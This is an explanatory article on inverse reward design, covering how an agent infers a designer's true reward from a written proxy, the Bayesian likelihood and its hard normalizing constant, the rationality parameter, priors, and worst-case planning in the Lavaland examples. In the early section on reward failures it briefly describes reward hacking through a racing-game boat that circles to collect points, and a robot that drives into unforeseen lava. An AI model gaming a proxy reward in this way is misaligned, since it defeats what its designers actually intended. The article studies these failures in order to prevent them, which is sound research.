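# Inverse reward design: inferring what designers want from the rewards they write

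## Why a written reward is treated as evidence of intent

Inverse reward design (IRD) uses the reward function written for an artificial agent to infer what its designer wants. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can bring about, and the agent chooses actions to maximize the total. Ordinarily the agent treats this function as the complete definition of its task, but under IRD it treats the function as evidence about the task and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

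Alice, an engineer, wants a mobile robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and uses its output to write a reward for reaching the target fast and avoiding grass where possible. The robot does well, but then it goes somewhere with lava. The perception system has no category for lava and returns a meaningless label, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary number, so the robot may well drive straight in. When Dylan Hadfield-Menell later retold the story to Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, he explained the oversight by adding that the robot was going to all fifty US states and nobody had thought about Hawaii.

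Even with a perfect lava detector, the robot would have the same problem, because Alice never decided how bad lava is. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separates failures in which an algorithm performs worse than its makers promised from failures in which it optimizes its stated objective very well but the objective is wrong. Better algorithms help with the first kind but are likely to make the second more harmful, because people will give more capable systems more important jobs, and those systems will find more of the gaps between what the designer specified and what the designer wanted.

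### Rewards and how they go wrong

Researchers usually describe an agent like Alice's robot with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In symbols:

M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) the probability of reaching state s′ from state s by action a, r the reward function, and H the number of steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Without r, the other four elements form a *world model*, which describes how the world behaves but not what would be good in it.

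A trajectory is the record of one run, state by state and action by action:

ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

Features are the measured properties of a trajectory that the reward function can refer to, such as the number of steps on dirt or on grass:

φ(ξ) = (φ₁, φ₂, …)

A linear reward gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose Alice gives the target a weight of +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, the values that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used in one of their experiments. A run with six steps on dirt, two on grass and one on the target then scores 0.6 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.2. Now add a feature that counts steps on lava. Alice tests her reward where there is no lava, so this feature is zero on every trajectory and its weight doesn't affect the score. Weights of +5 and −1,000 produce exactly the same behaviour there, so she can't tell them apart by testing.

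The reward Alice writes down is the *proxy reward*. The reward that would express what she wants is the *true reward*, which nobody observes directly. The situations she had in mind are the *training environment*, and the new place where the robot must act is the *test environment*.

The drive into the lava is a negative side effect, in which the designer leaves something important out of the reward and the agent disregards it. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the true reward. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that circles in place to collect points and never wins the race. Points and winning may well be correlated while the designer is writing the reward, so a reward for either would produce the same sensible racing. The correlation ends only once the boat finds a loop where it can score without finishing.

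In both failures, nothing in the training environment distinguished the proxy from another reward that the designer would have much preferred. In one case the environment contained no lava, and in the other, scoring points always coincided with winning.

IRD keeps the written reward but changes how the agent interprets it. Written rewards are worth keeping because hand-coding behaviour, say for a robot in a cluttered room, is too hard. In Hadfield-Menell's account, that difficulty is why the field moved from specifying behaviours to specifying goals. In his conversation with Filan, he also suggested that researchers settled on reward functions because they carry a lot of information about what people want. IRD doesn't rely on designers to penalize every kind of misbehaviour in advance, because they are bad at foreseeing it.

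### The reward design problem

Before anyone can reason backwards from a proxy reward, there has to be an account of how designers arrive at one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build theirs on earlier work that started from a rather different worry. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function one should give to a learning agent, supposing that one already knows how to judge its life as a whole. Their answer has four ingredients: an agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a distribution over environments, and a *fitness function* F that gives a score to the agent's entire history h. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

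r∗ = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward differed from the fitness function. In one, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues searched through 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because rewards that made drinking too attractive kept the agent from eating often enough. The best value was 0.04.

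Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that rewarding an agent for something the designer does not value can work better than rewarding only what the designer values, because it compensates for the agent's limits. They simulated a bird hunting for worms in three dead-end corridors and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The designer cared only about worms eaten. Adding a reward for actions the bird had not tried recently helped a short-sighted bird, sometimes more than two extra steps of foresight would have, because it made the bird search systematically when no worm was within its planning range. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere, rewarding only worms eaten worked as well as any other reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues likewise distinguish the objective reward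 used to evaluate the agent's behaviour from the reward the designer chooses to guide it.

In all of this the designer knows what counts as success and the agent is the limited party. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn that around. They suppose that the agent plans reasonably well and that the *designer* is limited, so that the proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes. They write the reward design problem as

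P = ⟨r∗, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃)⟩

where r∗ is now the true reward, M̃ is the world model of the training environment, R̃ is the set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and π is the designer's picture of how the agent will behave in M̃ when given the proxy r̃. The designer's job is to pick r̃ so that this behaviour scores well on r∗. The inverse problem swaps what is known for what is unknown:

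⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(· | r̃, M̃), r̃⟩

Now the proxy r̃ is given, and R is a set of candidates for the true reward r∗. The task is to recover r∗, or at least a probability distribution over what it might be.

A designer may still deliberately reward or penalize something she does not care about, as with the penalty for thirst, because it makes the agent behave well. This need not mislead an agent that uses IRD, because under the definition, a proxy's quality depends on the behaviour it leads to, whether or not it resembles the true reward.

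### What the designer's choice reveals

The inference assumes that the better the behaviour a proxy reward produces in the training environment, judged by the designer's true goal, the more likely the designer is to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability formula that includes a number for how reliable the designer is.

If two candidate rewards would lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, Alice's success there is not evidence for one over the other. The robot should therefore treat them as equally likely, whichever she wrote. This applies to a reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it. Her choice is informative about dirt and grass, however. If she had preferred grass, she would have seen the reward she wrote produce poor behaviour, and she would probably have written a different one.

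The inference is therefore useful because it makes the robot unsure about particular things rather than everything. The robot should be fairly confident about the trade-off between a longer path and a few steps on grass, but have very little idea whether lava is good or bad. As Hadfield-Menell pointed out to Filan, the unfamiliar terrain might, for all the robot can tell, be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. To stay away from lava, the robot also needs a cautious rule for planning under uncertainty.

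Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the example of a person who writes a proxy reward for a coffee-making robot, based on the taste, cost and caffeine content of drinks. The person tests the proxy only on options that involve legal purchases. Later the robot discovers black-market producers whose beans are cheap but whose farming ruins the environment. A robot that took the proxy literally would favour these beans, but one using IRD would be very uncertain about them, because buying them was not an option when the person judged the proxy to be good enough.

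The assumption that a designer is competent inside the training environment, though possibly careless outside it, fits one kind of engineering practice fairly well. Hadfield-Menell asked Filan to imagine a company that makes household robots and fills a warehouse with mock living rooms. Its roboticists adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The company has then checked the robot's behaviour and knows what was in the warehouse. The assumption fits less well when the training environment exists only in the designer's head, as a picture of where the robot will probably go, because the robot has to estimate that picture too. Hadfield-Menell compares the robot to an employee who does not know what circumstances the boss was imagining, and who will therefore have trouble interpreting the boss's goals and will miss things.

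There is also a case for machines that do exactly what they are told, because they can be easier to predict. Filan compared Emacs, a text editor that displays the letters he types, with Google's search engine, which guesses what he meant. He finds Emacs easy to reason about, while Google's guesses are often helpful but much harder to predict. Predictability seems valuable in a system that can do serious damage. Hadfield-Menell agreed that there is a tension, but replied that Emacs has a far smaller range of behaviour, and that in the complex settings where people use AI, "predictable" often means predictably bad. His reply is fair for Alice's robot, since one can predict with some confidence that the literal version ends up in the lava. But it does not show that a designer could foresee what a robot that interprets its instructions would do instead.

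### Demonstrations, words and a game of two turns

IRD takes its name and much of its outlook from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Planning produces behaviour from a reward, and IRL reverses this by observing behaviour, typically demonstrations by a person who is roughly good at the task, and inferring the reward that the person was pursuing. IRD tries to infer the same thing from a reward function that somebody wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see the two as complementary. Other researchers had already inferred goals from how people steer under shared control, or from how they compare two options. Writing a reward function is another kind of human behaviour, and it needs its own model of how what people write relates to what they want.

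Because IRD uses a written reward instead of a demonstration, Alice never has to drive the robot herself, which matters for tasks that people can describe better than they can perform. But a proxy reward, unlike a demonstration, does not show behaviour directly. One has to work out what an agent would do with it, which depends on the environment, so the definition of IRD includes the training environment as well as the proxy.

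The closest analogy comes from linguistics. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence does not strictly imply it. They reason that a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this *pragmatic* interpretation, in which the listener asks why the speaker chose these words over the alternatives. Recent models of it start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. The speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and the real listener infers from the words what the speaker meant. In IRD, the literal listener corresponds to an agent that optimizes the reward exactly as written, the speaker to the designer, and the real listener to the robot that uses IRD.

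The analogy also explains why some omissions are more informative than others. The listener learns something when the speaker doesn't say "all", because the speaker was talking about those apples and would have said "all" if it were true. The robot learns almost nothing from Alice not mentioning lava. She was thinking about lawns and paths, where a penalty for lava would have changed nothing, so she had no reason to include one even if she wanted the robot to avoid lava.

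Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, so it leaves out the way speakers adapt to their listeners. Hadfield-Menell observes that spending five minutes writing a reward function for a coffee machine makes sense only for someone who counts the better coffee it will make later, not for someone who wants a single cup. To capture this, he and several colleagues had proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game between a person and a robot who share a reward that only the person knows. The robot's task is to help the person rather than imitate them. After watching someone's morning routine, a robot that played the game well would have the coffee ready, while one that naively copied the inferred reward would try to drink the coffee itself.

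Hadfield-Menell described IRD to Filan as a CIRL game with two turns. The person moves first, looking at the training environment and choosing a proxy reward. The robot then acts, perhaps for many steps, in a new environment that the person did not know about, trying to earn as much of the true reward as it can.

Filan pointed out that the designer in this game writes for an agent that will take the proxy literally, but the agent that receives it will interpret it. A designer who knew this might write a different proxy, the robot might then read that one differently, and it is unclear how many rounds of mutual adjustment to allow. Hadfield-Menell granted that harder thinking could change which proxy is best. He doubted that this model was the place to study it, because the model leaves out the fact that designers already choose their training environments partly to convey what matters. A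 designer who realizes that the robot may meet lava would do best to put some lava in the training environment and write the reward again. The two-turn game covers cases where the designer never realizes this, since the robot would have nothing to infer if the designer could foresee every environment and write the true reward at the first attempt.

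## How the intended reward is inferred from the chosen one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to infer from Alice's proxy what she wants. The resulting formula is short, but its normalizing constant is both the most informative part and the hardest to compute.

### What goes in and what comes out

The calculation uses the same inputs as the inverse problem: the proxy, now given as a list of weights w̃; the set R̃ of possible proxies; the training environment M̃; and the agent model π(ξ | w̃, M̃). It adds a prior P(w), which gives each candidate w for the true reward a probability before the proxy is considered.

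The output is the posterior P(w | w̃, M̃), the probability of each candidate once the robot has seen the proxy. The robot keeps the candidates it began with, some now much more probable than others, instead of producing a corrected reward function.

The candidate true rewards need not come from the same set as the proxies. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) limits the designer to linear rewards over features chosen in advance. The true reward may be much more complex, as long as one can put a prior on it and approximately compute a posterior. This works because the inference uses a proxy only through the behaviour it produces.

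Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the *maximum-entropy* agent model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃ᵀφ(ξ))

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and exp(x) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x. Such an agent mostly follows trajectories that score well on the proxy but sometimes takes a slightly worse one. The method does not require this assumption. Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis that any rule that turns a proxy into behaviour can serve as the agent model, and Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, assume that the agent takes the single best trajectory under its proxy.

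### From true reward to proxy, and back

Suppose the designer writes w̃ and an agent acts on it in the training environment. The average feature totals of the agent's trajectories are the *feature expectations* of the proxy:

φ̃ = E[φ(ξ)], where ξ follows π(· | w̃, M̃)

Rewards are linear here, so the average true reward of this behaviour is w∗ᵀφ̃, where w∗ stands for the true weights. A perfect designer would pick the proxy that makes this number as large as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a designer who usually picks well but can slip:

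P(w̃ | w∗, M̃) = exp(β w∗ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w∗)

This is the *likelihood*, the probability of the proxy if w∗ is the true reward. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the designer picks proxies that lead to good behaviour. With β = 1, a proxy whose behaviour is worth one more unit of true reward is about 2.7 times as likely to be the one she writes. The normalizing constant Z̃ makes the probabilities of all the possible proxies add up to one:

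Z̃(w∗) = the sum of exp(β w∗ᵀφ̃ᵥ) over every proxy v in R̃

Here φ̃ᵥ denotes the feature expectations of the alternative proxy v. If the weights can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum.

Bayes' rule then multiplies the likelihood of the observed proxy by the prior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

The right-hand side depends on the weights Alice wrote only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there give the same posterior.

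### Two routes to the target

In a simple example, Alice's training environment has only two routes to the target. Route A takes six steps, all on dirt, and Route B takes four, two of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and the agent takes the best route under its proxy, as in the model of Ratner and colleagues. Alice can set the extra weight on grass to 0 or −2. Her proxy gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about it.

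With a grass weight of 0, route A scores −6 and route B scores −4, so the agent takes route B across the grass. Alice picks a weight of −2, which lowers route B's score to −4 − 4 = −8, so the agent takes route A along the dirt path.

Her true weight on grass may be 0 or −2, and her true weight on lava −10 or +10. Before seeing the proxy, the robot considers all four combinations equally likely. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would pick −2 depends on how the two routes compare under her true reward. If she really does mind grass, it is

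e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

and if she doesn't, it is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

Multiplying each by the prior of ¼ and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior.

| True grass weight | True lava weight | True score of route A | True score of route B | Probability that Alice picks −2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
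| −2 | +10 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0 | −10 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0 | +10 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot now assigns an 88 per cent probability to Alice disliking grass. Its probability that she dislikes lava is still 50 per cent, because neither route contained any. This would be true whatever weight Alice had written for lava.

Replacing the perfect route-taker with the maximum-entropy agent lowers the figure for grass to about 0.82. That agent sometimes takes the worse route under either proxy, so the two proxies differ less in value to Alice, and her choice between them reveals slightly less about the reward she intends.

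The result also depends on what else Alice could have written. Any grass weight between 0 and −1 is too weak to keep the agent off the grass. If she could have chosen −2 or any of ten such weights (0, −0.1, and so on down to −0.9), she picked the only one of the eleven options that leads to the dirt path, and the robot's confidence that she dislikes grass rises to 0.97. If she could instead have chosen 0, −2 or nine other weights below −1, ten of the eleven options lead to the dirt path. She might well have picked one of them by accident, so the robot's confidence rises only to 0.63. If −2 had been the only option, her choice would have given the robot no information, and it would have stayed at 50:50.

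### Why the normalizing constant is so hard to compute

Comparing the candidates requires Z̃ as well as exp(β wᵀφ̃). In the route example, route A has no grass on it, so it scores −6 whether Alice minds grass or not, and the robot would learn nothing from that score alone. Her choice is informative because the route she turned down scores −4 under one candidate and −8 under the other, and that route appears only in Z̃.

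To compute Z̃, the robot has to work out what an agent would have done under every proxy that Alice might have written, which takes a separate planning run in the training environment for each proxy. The route example needs two runs, but ten features with ten possible weights each would need ten billion.

Bayes' rule involves a second sum, which is easy to confuse with this one. It runs over all candidate *true rewards*, and dividing by it turns the posterior into proper probabilities. This sum is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities, and Mindermann and colleagues point out that it requires no extra planning. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mistook one sum for the other in the submitted draft and worried that there was "substantial confusion" at the heart of the paper, but raised the score once the authors cleared this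 up.

Statisticians have met this difficulty elsewhere. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, explain why the usual way around an unknown constant does not work here. That usual way is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a distribution by wandering through it. In the Metropolis version, which Ratner and colleagues use for reward design, one starts at some candidate w, proposes a nearby candidate w′, and moves there or stays put depending on the ratio of their probabilities. Over many steps the chain visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability. Any constant common to both candidates cancels from the ratio, so nobody needs to know it. But Z̃ differs from candidate to candidate, so it does not cancel:

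P(w′ | w̃, M̃) / P(w | w̃, M̃) = [exp(β w′ᵀφ̃) P(w′)] / [exp(β wᵀφ̃) P(w)] × Z̃(w) / Z̃(w′)

In the route example, for a move from "Alice doesn't mind grass" to "Alice minds grass" with the lava weight unchanged, the first factor, which is easy to compute, is exactly 1. All the evidence comes from the second factor, which is e² ≈ 7.4.

Murray and colleagues call such a distribution *doubly intractable* because the chain is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step requires an infeasible calculation. Their algorithms avoid computing the constant but require exact samples from the likelihood. In reward design, this means sampling proxies with the same probabilities as a designer who has a given true reward, which is hard when there are many proxies. The alternative is to use an estimate of the constant. Murray and colleagues accept that this can give useful results but warn that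 the chain then no longer converges to the correct distribution, which can cause problems in practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this approach and offer two estimates.

### Estimating the constant from a sample of proxies

One estimate replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The robot draws weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, plans with each of them in the training environment, and records the resulting feature totals φᵢ. To these it adds φ_w, the feature totals it gets by planning with the candidate w itself. The estimate in Hadfield-Menell's thesis is

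Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σ exp(β wᵀφᵢ)

This formula appears in three different forms, so anyone implementing the method from the original paper should check it. The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the first term as wᵀφ_w, without an exponential. This can't be right, because in the route example the term would be −6 for a designer who minds grass, while the exponentials beside it are a few thousandths, so the probability of her choice would be negative. The version in the conference proceedings restores the exponential but omits β from it, which is correct only when β = 1. The thesis has both β and an exponential in every term, as does the corresponding formula in Ratner and colleagues, which averages over sampled proxies.

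Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added the candidate's own behaviour because they found that it helped. A footnote in the thesis suggests that it helps because the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials. φ_w is by definition the behaviour that scores highest under w, and a random sample may easily miss it.

In the route example, suppose the robot samples two proxies and both happen to lead to the dirt path. Without the extra term, it never finds the short cut that Alice turned down, so its probability that she minds grass stays at 0.5. With the extra term, it also plans for a designer who doesn't mind grass, finds the short cut, and raises that probability to 0.76, closer to the exact value of 0.88.

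The robot can plan once for each sampled proxy and reuse the result, because the behaviour under a proxy does not depend on which true reward the robot is considering. Only φ_w requires a new planning run for each candidate true reward. Checking 10,000 candidates against 100 sampled proxies therefore takes 10,100 planning runs, compared with more than a million without reuse. Hadfield-Menell considered this feasible in environments small enough for inverse reinforcement learning to run efficiently, and hoped that learned shortcuts would later extend it to larger ones.

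### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other estimate does away with alternative proxies and compares the chosen behaviour with every trajectory that the training environment allows:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, for a reason that takes only a few steps to see. In the maximum-entropy version of that method, a demonstrator with true reward w produces trajectory ξ with probability exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) / ∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ′)) dξ′. If there are β separate demonstrations, one multiplies their probabilities together. If all of them have the feature totals φ̃, the product is

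exp(β wᵀφ̃) / (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This is the likelihood with the new constant in place of Z̃. So the robot can work out how an agent would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then run inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A larger β represents more trust in Alice, and it need not be a whole number.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not surprised that this approximation works, since they view a proxy as merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment. In the route example, the approximation gives the same posterior as the exact calculation for every value of β. This is partly luck, because each of the two routes results from exactly one of the two proxies.

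The two calculations give different answers when more proxies lead to one route than to another. With Alice's eleven possible grass weights, the exact answer rose to 0.97 when most of them led across the grass and fell to 0.63 when most led along the dirt. The demonstration method gives 0.88 in both cases because it counts routes, regardless of how many proxies lead to each. It also compares Alice's choice with trajectories that no proxy on her list could have produced, such as wandering in circles. Whether this is a defect depends on how well the list is known. Real designers rarely work from a definite list of weights, and an exact calculation over an invented list may be no more accurate than a method that doesn't use one.

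### Why shifting the features changes nothing

Both forms of the constant also protect the inference from arbitrary choices in how engineers measure features. Suppose a faulty counter adds three grass steps to every route. The routes still compare exactly as before, but the true score of the dirt path is now −12 if Alice minds grass and −6 if she doesn't. A robot that compared these scores directly would become almost certain that she doesn't mind grass.

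Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior is immune to this. Add the same vector φ₀ to the features of every trajectory in the training environment. Under any weights v, each trajectory's reward then rises by the same amount, vᵀφ₀, so the ranking of trajectories stays as it was and the agent behaves as before. Its feature expectations simply become φ̃ + φ₀. In the likelihood, the numerator picks up a factor:

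exp(β wᵀ(φ̃ + φ₀)) = exp(β wᵀφ₀) × exp(β wᵀφ̃)

Every term in Z̃(w) gains the same factor as the numerator, exp(β wᵀφ₀), so the two cancel. With the demonstration method, the integral gains a factor exp(wᵀφ₀). Raising the integral to the power β turns this factor into exp(β wᵀφ₀), which also cancels.

As a result, a candidate reward is not favoured for scoring every trajectory highly. It has to score the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced highly *compared with the alternatives*. However, this leaves the overall level of each candidate reward undetermined in the posterior, so a planner needs a reference point that scores the same under every candidate before it can compare a route's scores across candidates.

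### How much to trust the designer

In the route example, the probability that Alice dislikes grass is 1 / (1 + e^(−2β)), where the 2 is the difference in true reward between the routes. A designer with β = 0 picks proxies at random, so the posterior equals the prior, 0.5. The probability is 0.55 at β = 0.1, 0.88 at β = 1, and above 0.9999 at β = 5. The probability that she dislikes lava is 0.5 for every β.

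As β grows without limit, the modelled designer becomes certain to choose the best available proxy. The robot then rules out every candidate reward under which another available proxy would have produced better behaviour in training. As Mindermann and colleagues point out, the robot learns only which proxy is best, not how the designer would rank the rest, so it can reach at most as many different conclusions as there are proxies.

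A high β is also risky when the designer makes a mistake. If Alice doesn't mind grass and picked −2 by accident, a robot with β = 5 is almost certain, wrongly, that she does mind it. Mindermann and colleagues report that most of the settings in their experiments had a moderate or small effect on the results, but that β may need tuning to data from the particular application. Too low a value wastes information, and too high a value can lead to overfitting, in which the robot treats the designer's errors as evidence of what she wants. They used 0.5 for both the simulated designer and the robot's assumption about her, so in their main tests the robot had the right value from the start, which can't be relied on with a real designer.

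Whether a value of β such as 0.5 is high or low depends on the size of the candidates' weights, because β always multiplies a reward in the formulas. If Alice measured rewards in units ten times smaller, so that a step subtracted 10 and two steps on grass subtracted an extra 40, β = 0.1 would give the same results that β = 1 gave before.

The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. If the routes differed by 0.2 instead of 2, Alice would choose the better proxy only 55 per cent of the time at β = 1. This seems reasonable, since a designer who watches her robot is more likely to notice a large mistake than a small one. But it is a simple assumption, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out systematic bias, where a designer repeatedly errs in the same direction. Experiments with people would have to test whether real designers err as the formula predicts.

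### What the prior decides

The prior matters most where the training environment provides no evidence. If the robot had begun 90 per cent sure that lava was harmful, Alice's proxy would have left it 90 per cent sure. But her choice multiplies the odds that she minds grass by 7.4, so a robot that began at 10 per cent would end at 45 per cent.

Mindermann and colleagues describe a limitation of the method, that it cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. This is true when the prior treats the features as unrelated, as in the route example, but not when the prior links them. Suppose the robot expects people who mind grass to mind lava too. It gives 40 per cent each to "minds both" and "minds neither", and 10 per cent each to the two mixed cases. Its initial probability that lava is bad is still 50 per cent, but this rises to 73 per cent once Alice penalizes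 grass. The whole increase depends on the assumed link, so it is only as justified as that assumption.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked what to do about the prior, and added that there would be no universal answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the prior should put some weight on a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a candidate reward with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever reward the designer writes.

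Suppose Alice's true weight on grass is −10, but the robot still considers only 0 and −2. When she chooses −2, the robot becomes 88 per cent sure that −2 is her true weight, and a higher β would make it more certain. It then meets a new short cut that saves five steps by crossing two squares of grass. The short cut is worth taking under either candidate, since the grass subtracts at most 4 from the reward. Under Alice's true weight, the grass subtracts 20, for a net loss of 15. Posterior probabilities add up to one even when every candidate fits badly, so the robot may be quite confident in whichever candidate fits least badly.

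An engineer can unintentionally exclude the true reward through the choice of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its colour, as amounts of red, green and blue. If lava is pure red, (255, 0, 0), and grass is a medium green, (0, 128, 0), the colour halfway between them is (127.5, 64, 0), a brown much like dirt. Alice wants dirt to have a higher reward than both grass and lava, but no choice of weights can achieve this, because a linear reward must give that brown the average of what it gives to the red and the green.

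Mindermann and colleagues observed this kind of failure in simulation. They gave a simulated designer a true reward with hundreds of terms for combinations of features, then ran the inference as if that reward were linear. The robot's posterior became narrow, but the robot still had high regret in new environments. This is worse than ordinary ignorance, because even the most cautious planner has no reason to avoid a situation that none of the rewards it considers treats as dangerous.

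## How the agent plans with what it inferred, and the Lavaland tests

Alice's robot leaves training 88 per cent sure that she dislikes grass and evenly split on whether she dislikes lava. In the test environment it finds two routes to the target. Route C takes three steps, one of them on lava, and route D takes seven, all on dirt. Each step still has a reward of −1. Which route to take depends on both the posterior and how the robot deals with its uncertainty.

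### Averages and worst cases

A robot that takes Alice's proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0. It scores route C at −3 and route D at −7, so it takes route C and drives across the lava.

One might expect a robot with a posterior to do better by choosing the route with the highest average score. Neither route crosses any grass, so only the lava weight matters:

| True lava weight | Posterior probability | Score of route C | Score of route D |
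|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.5 | −13 | −7 |
| +10 | 0.5 | +7 | −7 |
| Average | | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | | −13 | −7 |

The averages equal the literal scores, and this robot drives across the lava too. With linear rewards, averaging over the candidates amounts to planning with a single reward whose weights are the averages of theirs:

E[wᵀφ(ξ)] = E[w]ᵀφ(ξ)

Under this approach, the spread of the possible lava weights has no effect, so −10 and +10 lead to the same plan as −1,000 and +1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject it because it ignores the uncertainty that the inference found. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that in practice an agent planning this way would behave much like one that optimizes the literal proxy, though not identically, since the proxy is not always the most probable reward.

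Their robot instead gives each route the lowest score it gets under any candidate reward. Route C then scores −13 and route D −7, so the robot takes D, the dirt path. It chooses this route because lava might be bad and the dirt path is tolerable either way, even though it hasn't concluded that lava is bad.

Filan objected that maximizing expected utility is "the thing to do". Hadfield-Menell replied that caution compensates for knowledge missing from the prior. He and his colleagues had used a bell-shaped prior, out of laziness by his own account, and it does not reflect the fact that some mistakes are catastrophic or lead to dead ends. He suggested a prior that gives more probability to extreme values, but Filan pointed out that this would not help if the extremes were as good as they were bad. The prior would have to give bad extremes more weight than good ones. For example, if the two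 possible lava weights were −30 and +10, their average would be −10, route C would average −13, and a robot that maximized expected reward would take the dirt path too.

So worst-case planning can be consistent with expected utility if one believes that things the designer failed to foresee tend to be more bad than good. Hadfield-Menell accepted this but thought it might be easier to change the planning rule than to adjust a prior until it produced the desired behaviour. He also suspected that a robot planning with a simplified picture of the world will do better on average if it plans conservatively. But he said he would like to know what makes risk aversion the right policy, and compared it to the ability to switch a system off, which people want from a solution before they have a theory of why they should. Worst-case planning is therefore a heuristic here and does not follow from the inference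 itself.

### The worst case for a route and for a step

The robot cannot check every possible reward, so it draws a sample of weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on from the posterior and plans for the worst of those. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two versions of the rule. In one, the robot finds the worst candidate for each whole trajectory:

choose ξ to maximize minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

In the other, it finds the worst candidate for each step separately and adds up the results:

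choose ξ to maximize Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ)

Here φ(sₜ) stands for the features of the state at step t. The two versions give the same scores for routes C and D because there is only one kind of unfamiliar ground. They differ once there are two kinds. Suppose the test environment also has ice, and the robot has sampled two candidates. One gives lava −10 and ice +10, and the other gives lava +10 and ice −10. A third route takes one step on lava, one on ice and one on dirt. Over the whole route, the lava and ice rewards cancel under both candidates, leaving −1 for each step. The route therefore scores −3 and beats the dirt path, which scores −7. If the robot instead takes the worst case at each step, lava scores −11 under one candidate, ice scores −11 under the other, and dirt scores −1. The total is −23, so the robot stays on the dirt path.

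The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it can score each step with a different candidate reward, even though no single candidate in the sample gives the route so low a total. If lava and ice are both harmful, however, −23 is the correct score, and the whole-route version missed it only because neither sampled candidate penalized both. Small samples will often lack such a candidate. With five unfamiliar terrains, each as likely to be good as bad and independent of the others, ten samples have only a 27 per cent chance of including one in which all five are bad, but a more than 99 per cent chance that each terrain is bad in at least one sample.

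The step-by-step version is also easier to compute. It gives each state one fixed score, the lowest that any candidate reward assigns it, so the robot can use any ordinary planner. In the whole-route version, a step has no fixed score, because the worst candidate depends on the rest of the route. The problem is no longer an MDP, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a method based on linear programming for solving it.

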